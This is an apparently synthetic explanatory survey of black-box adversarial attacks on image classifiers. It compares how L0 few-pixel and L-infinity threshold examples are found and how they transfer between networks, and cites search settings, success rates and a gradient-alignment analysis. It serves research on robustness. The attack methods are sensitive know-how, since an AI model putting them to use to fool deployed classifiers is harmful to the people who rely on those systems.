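# How L0 and L-infinity black-box adversarial examples transfer between source and target networks

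## Adversarial examples, perturbation norms and the meaning of transfer

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, chains of simple layers whose parameters are learned from labelled pictures. The network receives a colour image as a list of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, that give the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel. It returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a network trained on it takes 3,072 numbers as input and returns ten scores.

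An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network mislabels it, though a person still sees what was there before. The alteration is called the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another, even one with a different design or training data. An attacker can therefore prepare the image on one network without accessing the network under attack until the attack itself.

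*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported both adversarial examples in deep networks and their transfer. The researchers altered images of handwritten digits until a small network misclassified all of them. A second network, trained on a separate half of the data, misclassified 5.9% of the same images, against 2.4% under random noise of about the same strength. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that examples transfer because networks respond almost linearly to their input and networks that learn the same task learn similar weights. It also introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the network's error. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) found that a decision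 tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples made on a logistic regression model, so transfer is not limited to neural networks. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) reported fooling a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind with 84.24% of the attack images, using only the labels it returned. These percentages are mainly of historical interest because they come from small models that mostly read digits, but the vocabulary and the ways of counting date from this period.

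### Measuring the size of a change

Attackers want the perturbation to be small, and "small" has several definitions. Write the perturbation as a list of differences, one for each colour value in the image. Four measures are in common use:

- L0 is the number of entries that differ from zero.
- L1 is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary straight-line distance.
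- L-infinity is the largest single difference, again ignoring its sign.

(L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every difference leaves it where it was, but the literature calls it one.)

A colour image of two by two pixels has twelve colour values. Change A raises one pixel's red by 30, lowers its green by 40, and raises a neighbouring pixel's blue by 120. Change B moves each of the twelve values by 10.

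| Measure | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| L0, counting pixels | 2 | 4 |
| L0, counting colour values | 3 | 12 |
| L1 | 30 + 40 + 120 = 190 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| L2 | √(900 + 1,600 + 14,400) = 130 | √1,200 ≈ 34.6 |
| L-infinity | 120 | 10 |

An L0 attack limits how many pixels can change, but not by how much, while an L-infinity attack limits how much any value can change. An L0 limit of two pixels allows change A but not change B, and an L-infinity limit of 10 allows B but not A.

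The two L0 rows need care because papers differ in what they count. Kotyan and Vargas (2022), who ran the central experiment on how the two families transfer in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, define L0 as the number of perturbed features and give pixels as an example, which is clear for greyscale images but ambiguous for colour. In the MetaMind paper, Papernot and colleagues treat a 32 by 32 colour image as 3,072 separate components, and one of their two attacks selects individual components to change. An L0 count of ten can therefore cover up to thirty colour values if it counts pixels, or as few as four pixels if it counts components. From here on, L0 counts pixels unless a particular paper does otherwise.

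The L0 budget of an attack is the largest number of pixels it may change, by any amount. The L-infinity budget is the largest amount by which it may change any single pixel value. L-infinity budgets are reported on two scales. An ε of 8/255 means eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale, while the MetaMind attack's ε of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, means about 76 steps. Kotyan and Vargas use one symbol, th, for both kinds of budget, which can mislead because the same th does not imply equal severity. At th = 10, their L0 attack may completely change ten pixels, about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, while their L-infinity attack may shift every value in the image by up to ten steps, about 4% of the range.

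Kotyan and Vargas exclude L1 and L2 because limiting the total change does not control how it is spread over the image, so a modest total can still make the image unrecognisable to people. Their example is an image with an L2 change of 356, which they compare with 765 as the maximum for altering one pixel. But 765 is the L1 maximum, three colours times 255, and the L2 maximum for one pixel is about 442. The error does not affect their argument, since 356 is below both figures. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 change of 356 could mean that every value shifted by six or seven steps or that a single pixel changed drastically, and we cannot tell which from the L2 figure alone.

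### Smallest change or most damaging change

Attacks also differ in what they optimise. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that fools the source, the network the attacker works on. For an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network assigns l to x + r and all pixel values stay in the valid range. They could only solve this approximately because the networks are non-convex.

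A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging change to an image within a set size limit. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the attack maximises the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) over all images within distance ε of the original. The fast gradient sign method is a one-step version of this with an L-infinity budget. Kotyan and Vargas limit the size of the perturbation to th in both of their attacks. The untargeted attack lowers the score of the correct class, and the targeted attack raises the score of a chosen wrong class.

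The choice between a minimum-norm and a fixed-budget attack affects transfer. A minimum-norm attack aims for the nearest point at which the source changes its label, so its examples lie just past the source's decision boundary, and a second network with a slightly different boundary may still classify them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by enlarging their perturbations without changing direction, from a typical size of 0.06 per pixel to 0.1. The error of the network trained on the other half of the data rose from 5.9% to 43%, while random noise at the larger size produced an error of 2.7%. Comparing a minimum-norm attack in L0 with a fixed-budget attack in L-infinity would therefore partly compare how far each attack moves the input, which could account for any difference in transfer.

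### Two meanings of "black-box"

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input value. A black-box attacker has neither. The term "black-box" covers two quite different situations, and *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, makes the distinction between them one of the main axes of its classification.

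A query attack submits inputs to the target network and uses the outputs to adjust its next attempt. The outputs may be a full set of class scores, the scores of the top few classes, or only the winning label. A transfer attack gets no such feedback, because it makes the example on another network and submits only the finished result. Some attacks combine the two methods. In the attack on MetaMind, the attackers queried the remote classifier for labels, used those labels to train a local substitute, and made their adversarial images on the substitute.

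The term "black-box" causes confusion because it can describe the attacker's access to either the source or the target network. In most research on transfer, it describes only access to the target. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, for instance, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) give their attacker full white-box access to the source network, but no access to the target's parameters, gradients or predictions. Kotyan and Vargas, by contrast, call their few-pixel (L0) and threshold (L-infinity) attacks black-box because the attacks find examples by querying a network for its scores, without using gradients.

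Their transfer experiment combines the two meanings. They ran query attacks on one network, then tested the resulting images on other networks that the search had not used. This is a query attack on the first network and a transfer attack on the others. The high success rate that a query attack can reach on the network it queries is therefore weak evidence of how the same images will do elsewhere, because the search fitted them to that network.

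The attacker makes the adversarial example on the source network and then gives it to the target network. Other papers call the source the "surrogate" or "substitute" and the target the "victim". The term "target network" is unrelated to "targeted attack". The direct success rate is the share of images for which an attack run on a network fools that same network. Kotyan and Vargas call this rate "adversarial accuracy", and a higher value means the network is more vulnerable to the attack.

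### Counting transfers

The transfer rate is the share of examples made on the source that the target misclassifies. It is defined for an ordered pair, since swapping source and target gives a different experiment. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, which make 3,540 ordered pairs (60 × 59). The rate can differ greatly between the two directions. For two of the simple linear classifiers in the 2013 study, it was 87.1% one way and 11.7% the other, although the perturbations were also larger in the direction with the higher rate.

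The definition still leaves open which examples to count. Here are ten invented images. The source labels all ten correctly before the attack.

| Image | Target right on the original? | Example fools the source? | Target wrong on the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | yes | no | no |
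| 7 | yes | no | no |
| 8 | yes | no | no |
| 9 | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | no | no | yes |

The direct success rate on the source is 5 in 10. For the transfer rate there are at least four defensible answers:

| Examples in the count | Target wrong | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Only images the target had right (1 to 8) | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Only examples that fooled the source (1 to 4, and 9) | 4 of 5 | 80% |
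| Both conditions (1 to 4) | 3 of 4 | 75% |

Images 9 and 10 raise the rate even though the target misclassifies them without an attack. Examples that failed on the source lower it, because a change too weak to fool the network it was designed for will not often fool another one, although image 5 shows that it can.

Papers use different rows of this table. Mamede and colleagues count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, so that its ordinary errors do not count as successful attacks. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) goes further and defines the rate as a conditional probability, because a joint probability would also depend on the accuracy of both networks and the attack's success on the source. Wang and colleagues take all adversarial examples and compare the target's answers with the true labels. Papernot and colleagues' 2016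 study of different kinds of classifier formally defines transfer by comparing the target's own labels before and after the change, which would exclude images 9 and 10 from the successes if the target repeats the same wrong label. The rates they report are simpler, the percentage of examples that the target misclassifies. When comparing models of the same kind, they also tuned the attacks until nearly every example fooled its source, so failures on the source have little effect on those rates.

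These choices affect published transfer rates. Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses two standard network designs, ResNet-50 as the source and VGG-16 as a target. The fast gradient sign method fools ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images, and VGG-16 misclassifies 54.6% of the same examples, so at least some of the examples that VGG-16 misclassifies must have failed on ResNet-50. Replacing a basic iterative attack with a stronger one raised the error rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 84.7%, but the rate on a target hardened by training on adversarial examples rose only from 39.7% to 43.6%. Much of the hardened network's roughly 40% error rate probably comes from images it misclassifies without any attack.

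In the 2013 study, one deliberately over-regularised linear classifier misclassified 21.2% of its unaltered training images and 21.1% of the versions altered to fool a small two-hidden-layer network. The 21.1% transfer rate is therefore no evidence that the attack had any effect. The MetaMind classifier, by contrast, had an accuracy of 94.97%, so its ordinary errors can explain only about five of the 84.24 points.

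For targeted attacks, or when the question is whether two networks make the same mistake, an example counts as transferring only if both networks give it the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier gave the same wrong label to 54.6% of the examples that had fooled a deep network. Among the examples that both models got wrong, the figure was 84.6%.

The comparison between L0 and L-infinity depends most on whether the transfer rate includes examples that fail on the source. Suppose an L0 attack fools the source on 40 of 100 images and an L-infinity attack fools it on 80. Suppose also that half of the examples that fool the source in each group fool the target, and that none of the others do. The transfer rate is then 20% for L0 and 40% for L-infinity over all 100 images, but 50% for both over only the examples that fooled the source.

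## How few-pixel and threshold attacks find their examples

The number of examples that fail on the source network depends on the search that produces them. Kotyan and Vargas's few-pixel (L0) and threshold (L-infinity) attacks both search for changes within the budget th that lower the source's score for the correct class.

Without gradients to show which change would lower that score, each attack has to try changes and use the resulting scores to choose better ones. Kotyan and Vargas compared two general-purpose methods for doing this, differential evolution and CMA-ES.

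### Turning a perturbation into a list of numbers

Both methods work on lists of numbers, so each attack needs a way to write a perturbation as a list. The few-pixel attack takes its encoding from the one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, introduced. Five numbers describe one changed pixel: its column, its row and its new red, green and blue values. A budget of th pixels needs 5 × th numbers, from 5 at th = 1 to 50 at th = 10. A list of that length cannot change more than th pixels, so the search never has to check the budget. (It can change fewer, if two sets of coordinates land on the same pixel.)

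The threshold attack uses one number for every colour value in the image, which makes 3,072 numbers on CIFAR-10. Raising th widens the range of each number but does not add more numbers. The search space is much larger than the few-pixel attack's. Changing a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image allows about 17 billion combinations of position and colour. A threshold attack at th = 1, where each value can fall by one, stay the same or rise by one, allows 3 to the power 3,072 combinations, a number with 1,466 digits.

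Su and colleagues fooled three networks on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel. Their better-known figures of 64% to 73% come from Kaggle's version of the test set, which includes rotated, clipped and blurred images. A follow-up, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), changed five pixels by an average of 19 steps per colour. The open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes the few-pixel and threshold attacks as PixelAttack and ThresholdAttack.

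### One generation of differential evolution

Differential evolution keeps a population of candidate lists and tries to improve each one separately. In the one-pixel attack the population is 400. The starting positions are uniformly random, and the starting colours come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. For every candidate in turn, the method picks three members of the population at random and adds half the difference between two of them to the third:

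| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member a | 10 | 20 | 240 | 50 | 30 |
| Member b | 14 | 8 | 100 | 90 | 250 |
| Member c | 6 | 12 | 40 | 130 | 50 |
| Child: a + 0.5 × (b − c) | 14 | 18 | 270 | 30 | 130 |

(The formula printed in the one-pixel paper adds b and c, which looks like a misprint, since the method takes its name from the difference.)

Kotyan and Vargas's repair rule for differential evolution replaces any out-of-range value, such as the red value of 270, with a random one inside the range. The attack then changes the pixel, queries the network and compares the child only with the parent in the same place in the population. Whichever gives the correct class the lower score survives. Because the child doesn't compete with the rest of the population, candidates at quite different positions in the image can survive together for many generations. The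 steps shrink without any explicit rule, because the differences between candidates get smaller as the population converges.

### One generation of CMA-ES

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, does not carry candidates over from one generation to the next. It keeps a normal distribution, which one can picture as a cloud of points with a centre, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix that sets the cloud's shape. Su and colleagues had already suggested it as a possible improvement on differential evolution. In outline, following Hansen's tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), one generation goes as follows:

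1. Draw a set of candidates at random from the cloud.
2. Repair any values that are out of range, query the network on each resulting image and rank the candidates by score.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the best candidates, usually about half of them, with the most weight on the best.
4. Stretch the cloud along the directions in which the centre has recently moved and in which the best candidates lay.
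5. Adjust σ. As *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) describes the rule, σ grows if the recent moves of the centre add up to a longer path than random selection would produce, and otherwise shrinks.

The repair rule differs from the one for differential evolution. A colour value beyond the limit goes back to the limit, so 270 becomes 255. Pixel positions wrap around the image, so column 33 becomes column 1.

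*The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) gives the default number of candidates per generation as 4 + ⌊3 log d⌋ for a list of d numbers, which is 8 for one pixel and 28 for the threshold attack. Kotyan and Vargas allowed CMA-ES 40,000 evaluations per image in the few-pixel attack and 39,200 in the threshold attack. They probably used the default, since 39,200 is exactly 1,400 generations of 28.

The listed settings for differential evolution are 100 generations in both attacks, with a population of 400 for the few-pixel attack and 3,072 for the threshold attack. This gives 40,000 evaluations for the few-pixel attack, in line with CMA-ES, but about 307,000 for the threshold attack, nearly eight times what CMA-ES had for the same task.

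### Which method finds more examples

Kotyan and Vargas tested both methods on 100 images with ResNet, a standard convolutional network, and CapsNet, which groups its neurons into "capsules" and routes signals between them dynamically. The figures are direct success rates.

| Attack and network | Method | th = 1 | th = 3 | th = 5 | th = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-pixel, ResNet | Differential evolution | 24% | 70% | 75% | 79% |
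| | CMA-ES | 12% | 52% | 73% | 85% |
| Few-pixel, CapsNet | Differential evolution | 21% | 37% | 49% | 57% |
| | CMA-ES | 20% | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| Threshold, ResNet | Differential evolution | 5% | 23% | 53% | 82% |
| | CMA-ES | 33% | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| Threshold, CapsNet | Differential evolution | 11% | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| | CMA-ES | 13% | 34% | 72% | 97% |

CMA-ES outperforms differential evolution in all eight threshold comparisons, though by only one or two points in two of them, despite having far fewer evaluations. Kotyan and Vargas attribute this to the large search space. They suggest that differential evolution lets some variables settle too early, while CMA-ES keeps producing slightly different candidates.

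Adapting the covariance matrix, the feature CMA-ES is named for, can't have contributed much to the attack. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Low Effective Dimensionality* (2024) lists default learning rates for the matrix that are roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of variables. With 3,072 variables, 1,400 generations would replace only about 0.2% of the matrix, so the distribution of candidates would keep almost the same shape it started with.

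The averaging in step 3 is a more likely reason. A random change to 3,072 values helps in some places and hurts in others, and differential evolution can only accept or reject the whole child. When CMA-ES averages its best candidates, the changes that tend to help add up and the accidental ones partly cancel. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, show this for natural evolution strategies, a simpler relative of CMA-ES, where a score-weighted average of nearby random samples approximates a multiple of the gradient. CMA-ES also had 1,400 generations, against 100 for differential evolution. The repair rules may have helped CMA-ES too. Good L-infinity perturbations tend to sit at the limit, and CMA-ES puts overshooting values there, while differential evolution does not.

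Kotyan and Vargas say differential evolution and CMA-ES had the same number of wins in the few-pixel attack, but in their table differential evolution has six and CMA-ES has two. Three of the eight gaps are one or two points, too small to mean much on 100 images. CMA-ES averages good candidates, which is less useful in this attack. If one good candidate changes a pixel in the top left corner and another changes one in the bottom right, their average changes a pixel in the middle, which may do nothing, while differential evolution can keep both candidates.

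The CapsNet results also show how much a direct success rate depends on the method. At th = 10 the threshold attack fools CapsNet on 23% of images with one method and 97% with the other. A low rate can mean that the network is robust or that the search was poor.

### Direct success rates on seven networks and three defences

Kotyan and Vargas then attacked five more networks and three defended versions of ResNet, again with 100 images each. The three defences were adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, total variance minimisation, which smooths the images, and feature squeezing, which reduces their detail. Under each th, the first figure is the few-pixel attack's success rate and the second is the threshold attack's.

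| Network | Accuracy without attack | th = 1 | th = 3 | th = 5 | th = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 95.12% | 11% / 15% | 55% / 97% | 75% / 98% | 94% / 100% |
| DenseNet | 94.54% | 9% / 23% | 43% / 68% | 66% / 72% | 78% / 74% |
| ResNet | 92.67% | 12% / 33% | 52% / 71% | 73% / 76% | 85% / 83% |
| Network in Network | 90.87% | 18% / 11% | 62% / 86% | 81% / 88% | 90% / 92% |
| AllConv | 88.46% | 11% / 9% | 31% / 70% | 57% / 73% | 77% / 75% |
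| CapsNet | 79.03% | 21% / 13% | 37% / 34% | 49% / 72% | 57% / 97% |
| LeNet | 73.57% | 58% / 44% | 86% / 96% | 94% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| Adversarial training | 87.11% | 22% / 3% | 52% / 12% | 66% / 25% | 86% / 57% |
| Total variance minimisation | 47.55% | 16% / 4% | 12% / 4% | 20% / 6% | 24% / 14% |
| Feature squeezing | 92.37% | 17% / 26% | 49% / 63% | 69% / 66% | 78% / 74% |

Kotyan and Vargas present these as CMA-ES results, but the few-pixel rates for CapsNet are the differential evolution figures from the earlier comparison. With CMA-ES, the rate at th = 10 was 41%.

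At th = 10, the two attacks' success rates are within ten points of each other on eight of the ten networks. The exceptions are CapsNet and the adversarially trained ResNet. On CapsNet, the few-pixel attack succeeds on 57% of images (41% with CMA-ES) and the threshold attack on 97%. Even when allowed to change 127 pixels, an eighth of the image, the few-pixel attack failed on 12 of the 100 CapsNet images. On the ResNet, the few-pixel attack succeeds on 86% of images and the threshold attack on only 57%, because the network was trained on examples from projected gradient descent, a gradient-based L-infinity attack, and not on few-pixel examples.

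Attacks with similar success rates can also succeed on different images. On ResNet, the two attacks' success rates were only two percentage points apart at th = 10, yet only one of the two attacks succeeded on about 17% of the images. A transfer experiment that keeps only the examples that fooled the source network therefore compares the attacks on partly different sets of images.

The rates at th = 1 vary with the images attacked. When Kotyan and Vargas used a different set of images, the few-pixel rate on ResNet was 29% instead of 12%, and the threshold rate on WideResNet was 30% instead of 15%. The CapsNet contrast remained, at 63% and 97% for th = 10. Their claim that the threshold attack needs only about 12% of the one-pixel attack's perturbation does not match these later results. At th = 1, the mean L2 size was about 39 for the threshold attack and 172 to 192 for the few-pixel attack,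 a ratio of a little over 20%.

### Square Attack, Sparse-RS and their successors

Later attacks need far fewer than tens of thousands of queries per image. The best-known ones use random search, which keeps a single candidate, changes it at random and accepts the change only if it improves the result. They measure progress by the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means the network misclassifies the image.

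For L-infinity, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in a stripe by either +ε or −ε. At each step, it picks a square at a random position and sets each channel's shift across the whole square to +ε or −ε. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they go from about 50 pixels wide to 3 over 10,000 queries.

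Values stay at ±ε because Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful L-infinity perturbations usually lie at the limit almost everywhere. They chose squares because convolutional filters are square. With ε = 0.05, about 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on every correctly classified image in a sample of 1,000, after an average of 73 queries. Scattering each change over random pixels with independent signs raised the average to 401. The better of two CMA-ES attacks in the comparison needed 270. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

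*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adapts random search to L0 attacks. The attack picks k pixels at random and sets each of their colour values to either zero or the maximum, which leaves eight possible colours. Each step restores some of these pixels, changes new ones to random colours in their place, and keeps the swap if the margin falls. The attack swaps fewer pixels as the search proceeds. By changing 50 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet image, it raised the error rate of VGG-16 to 98.2% and that of ResNet-50 to 95.8%, including images each network already misclassified. The best white-box attack under the same limit reached 87.0% and 81.2%. Gradients are less useful here because each pixel is either changed or left alone. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) uses Sparse-RS as the black-box part of a standard set of L0 attacks.

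The strongest recent score-based L0 attack is probably BruSLeAttack (Vo et al., 2024). *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) calls it the state of the art and uses it with 10 and 30 pixels on CIFAR-10. According to *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026), BruSLeAttack replaces pixels of the image with pixels from a synthetic image and chooses among them by Bayesian search. The same paper describes newer attacks based on reinforcement learning. *RLGPA* (2026) needs only the predicted label, and it starts from an image that already fools the network and restores as many pixels as it can.

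No L-infinity attack leads as clearly. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), Square Attack succeeded on all the selected images from three datasets, but the paper's own method found much smaller changes. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces Square Attack's squares with regions that follow the image's content, and *GreedyPixel* (2025) works pixel by pixel with up to 20,000 queries. The consensus-based method of Roith and colleagues beat comparable searches on untargeted ImageNet attacks but came last on targeted ones.

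### Why early stopping leaves an example near the boundary

Most of these attacks stop as soon as they succeed. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes the general form as a loop that runs while the margin is positive and queries remain. Square Attack and Sparse-RS work this way. So does QuEry Attack, an evolutionary attack related to Square Attack, which Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper presented in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022).

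When a random search stops at its first success, the best image before the last step has a positive margin and the image after it has a negative one. The source's decision boundary, where the margin is zero, must cross the line between them, so the finished example is no further from the boundary than the length of the last step. If the search continued, it would keep lowering the margin and move deeper into the wrong class. Stopping early makes a fixed-budget attack behave somewhat like a minimum-norm attack, even when it uses the whole perturbation budget.

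When a search stops at its first success, the size of the last step limits how far past the decision boundary the example can land. Late in a Square Attack run on ImageNet, changing a square 3 pixels wide moves the image by at most 0.52 in L2, while the whole perturbation measures about 19, so the example is very close to the boundary. At the start, a square 50 pixels wide can move the image by 8.7, and if the initial stripes succeed on the first query, there is no previous step to set a limit. Few-pixel searches take coarser steps. If all the pixels change by similar amounts, swapping one pixel out of ten moves the image by about 45% of the length of the whole perturbation, so an L0 example can end up further past the boundary.

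The one-pixel results are consistent with this. On the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues stopped a targeted search when the target class's score passed 50%. That score averaged 65% to 79% in the successful examples, so the last step often went well past the threshold. On the original CIFAR-10 images, where the attack was harder, the wrong class's score in the untargeted attack averaged only 54% to 60%.

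Kotyan and Vargas do not say whether their searches stop at the first success, but the sizes of their examples suggest that many do not use the full budget. A threshold attack at th = 10 could reach an L2 size of 554 by moving every value ten steps. The mean L2 size was between 64 and 84 on six of the seven networks, and 185 on CapsNet. The first random candidates at th = 10 should have an L2 size of about 139, since σ starts at 2.5 steps, and that is already larger than the mean on those six networks. Most of the examples in the th = 10 averages therefore probably come from searches that had already succeeded at a smaller th.

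## Why an example can carry over, and how the norm matters

A black-box search run on the source network collects no information about the target network. If its examples still fool the target, either almost any change of that size would fool it, or the two networks respond to changes in similar ways. A short calculation with gradients distinguishes these possibilities and shows how the norm affects transfer.

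### The first-order calculation

Let g_s be the gradient of the source's loss at the original image, and g_t the gradient of the target's loss at the same image. On CIFAR-10 each gradient has 3,072 entries, one per colour value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. If the perturbation δ is small enough for the loss to be approximately linear, the target's loss changes by about g_t · δ, which is the sum of each entry of g_t times the change in its colour value.

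The attacker does not know g_t, and so chooses the δ that makes g_s · δ as large as the budget allows. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, solved this problem for L1, L2 and L-infinity, and the same reasoning extends to L0:

- With an L2 budget of ε, the best δ points along g_s and has length ε. The target's loss rises by ε × (gradient alignment) × (length of g_t), where gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between g_s and g_t.
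- With an L-infinity budget of ε, the best δ moves every colour value by ε in the direction given by the sign of g_s. Each coordinate where g_s and g_t have the same sign adds ε times the size of g_t's entry to the target's loss, and each coordinate where they differ subtracts it.
- With an L0 budget of k coordinates, the best δ puts large changes on the k coordinates where g_s has its largest entries. The sum is the same as for L-infinity, but it runs over only those k coordinates, and the multiplier is however far each value can move, up to 255 steps.

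(Strictly, an L0 attacker should rank coordinates by gradient entry times the room left in the valid range. An attack that counts pixels ranks whole pixels, with their three colours together.)

When source and target are the same network, each formula gives the rise that a white-box attack would achieve. For L2, the ratio of the transferred rise to the white-box rise equals the gradient alignment, so a perturbation transferred at an alignment of 0.1 has a tenth of the white-box effect. For L-infinity, the ratio depends on how often the signs of the two gradients agree, weighted by the target's gradient. For L0, it depends on whether the few coordinates that matter most to the source also matter to the target. Transfer between the same two networks can therefore be strong under one norm and weak under another.

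### Three factors and their record

Demontis and colleagues name three factors behind transfer. The size of the target's gradient limits how much damage an attack can do, whichever source the attacker uses. The alignment between the source's and target's gradients determines how much of that possible damage the attack achieves. The third factor, which does not appear in the formula, is the variability of the source's loss, meaning how much the loss at the attacked point changes when the source is retrained on a fresh sample of data. If it changes a lot, the attack may have found a peak in the loss that exists only for that source.

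The first test used L2 attacks on handwritten 8s and 9s, with separate sets of 5,900 images for training source and target. The sources were linear classifiers, kernel machines and small neural networks. Strongly regularised sources, which learn smoother functions, produced examples that transferred better on average, even when trained on a fifth of the data. Alignment also correlated significantly with the ratio of the target's error under a transferred attack to its error under a white-box attack.

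A second test, on Android malware, is closer to an L0 attack. Each app was a list of 5,000 binary features, and the attacker could add up to 30 of them. This was formally an L1 budget, but because the features are binary, it also limits how many can change. The main findings held, with one exception. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, had been easy targets for the digit attacks but were much harder to fool here. Demontis and colleagues explain that an L2 attack changes nearly every pixel and so crosses some threshold on every path through a tree. One tree switched its answer when a single pixel rose above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had moved that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Changing 30 features rarely affects all the trees. The two tests differ in data as well as norm, so the contrast is only suggestive.

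Other evidence on gradient alignment is mixed. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the cosine between gradients almost perfectly predicted transfer between different arrangements of one defence. *FlyHack* (2026) compared models of the fly's visual system with small convolutional networks. Between convolutional networks of the same size, the mean cosine was −0.08, yet examples transferred 50% of the time at a fixed budget. That figure comes from only six ordered pairs.

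Estimates of how well ordinary image classifiers align also vary. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports highly correlated gradients between independently trained CIFAR-10 networks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found gradients somewhat correlated between networks, and much less so when the architectures differed. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses a different measure of shared sensitivity and reports values near zero for pairs of ordinary networks and clearly above zero for pairs of adversarially trained ones.

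Adversarial training can change the factors in ways that have opposite effects on transfer. The 2026 study found stronger transfer among adversarially trained networks, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes their strength as sources to perturbations that disrupt visual features many networks use. The 2017 study found weaker transfer between two adversarially trained networks than between two ordinary ones. Both results are possible if the training raises alignment, which helps the attacker, but also shrinks the target's gradient, which hinders the attacker.

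Low alignment between the source and target gradients protects the target only from an attacker who works on the source alone. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) points out that an attacker with both gradients can move along the average of the two and fool both networks, even when the gradients are at right angles.

### An illustration with 3,072 and 30 coordinates

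Suppose that all gradient entries have the same magnitude and that the signs of g_s and g_t agree on each coordinate with probability p = 0.55, independently of the others. These conditions are invented to isolate the effect of the number of coordinates. Over n coordinates, the net agreement (the number that agree minus the number that disagree) has mean n(2p − 1) and standard deviation 2√(np(1 − p)).

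| | L-infinity, 3,072 coordinates | L0, ten pixels (30 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean net agreement | 307 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 55 | 5.4 |
| Mean as a share of all changed coordinates | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the target's loss rises by at least 5% of the source's rise | 99.7% | 64% |
| Chance that it rises by at least 20% of the source's rise | almost 0 | 36% |

On average, both attacks raise the target network's loss by a tenth of the amount they raise the source's. The L-infinity perturbation has nearly the same effect on the target every time, but the effect of the ten-pixel L0 perturbation varies widely. It lowers the target's loss in 23% of cases and sometimes raises it by far more than a tenth of the source's increase.

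By this calculation, whether L0 or L-infinity examples transfer more often depends on how large a rise it takes to fool the target. If a tenth of the source's rise is comfortably enough, L-infinity examples should nearly always transfer and L0 examples should fail fairly often. If the target takes more than that to fool, L-infinity examples should nearly always fail, but an occasional L0 example should still transfer.

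Assuming that coordinates are independent exaggerates the contrast between the two norms, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to matter in similar ways. If coordinates agreed or disagreed in blocks of ten, the L-infinity standard deviation would rise from 55 to 174, and the mean would be less than two standard deviations above zero. The three colour values of a pixel probably also agree or disagree together, which would increase the L0 standard deviation.

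### Where the calculation fails

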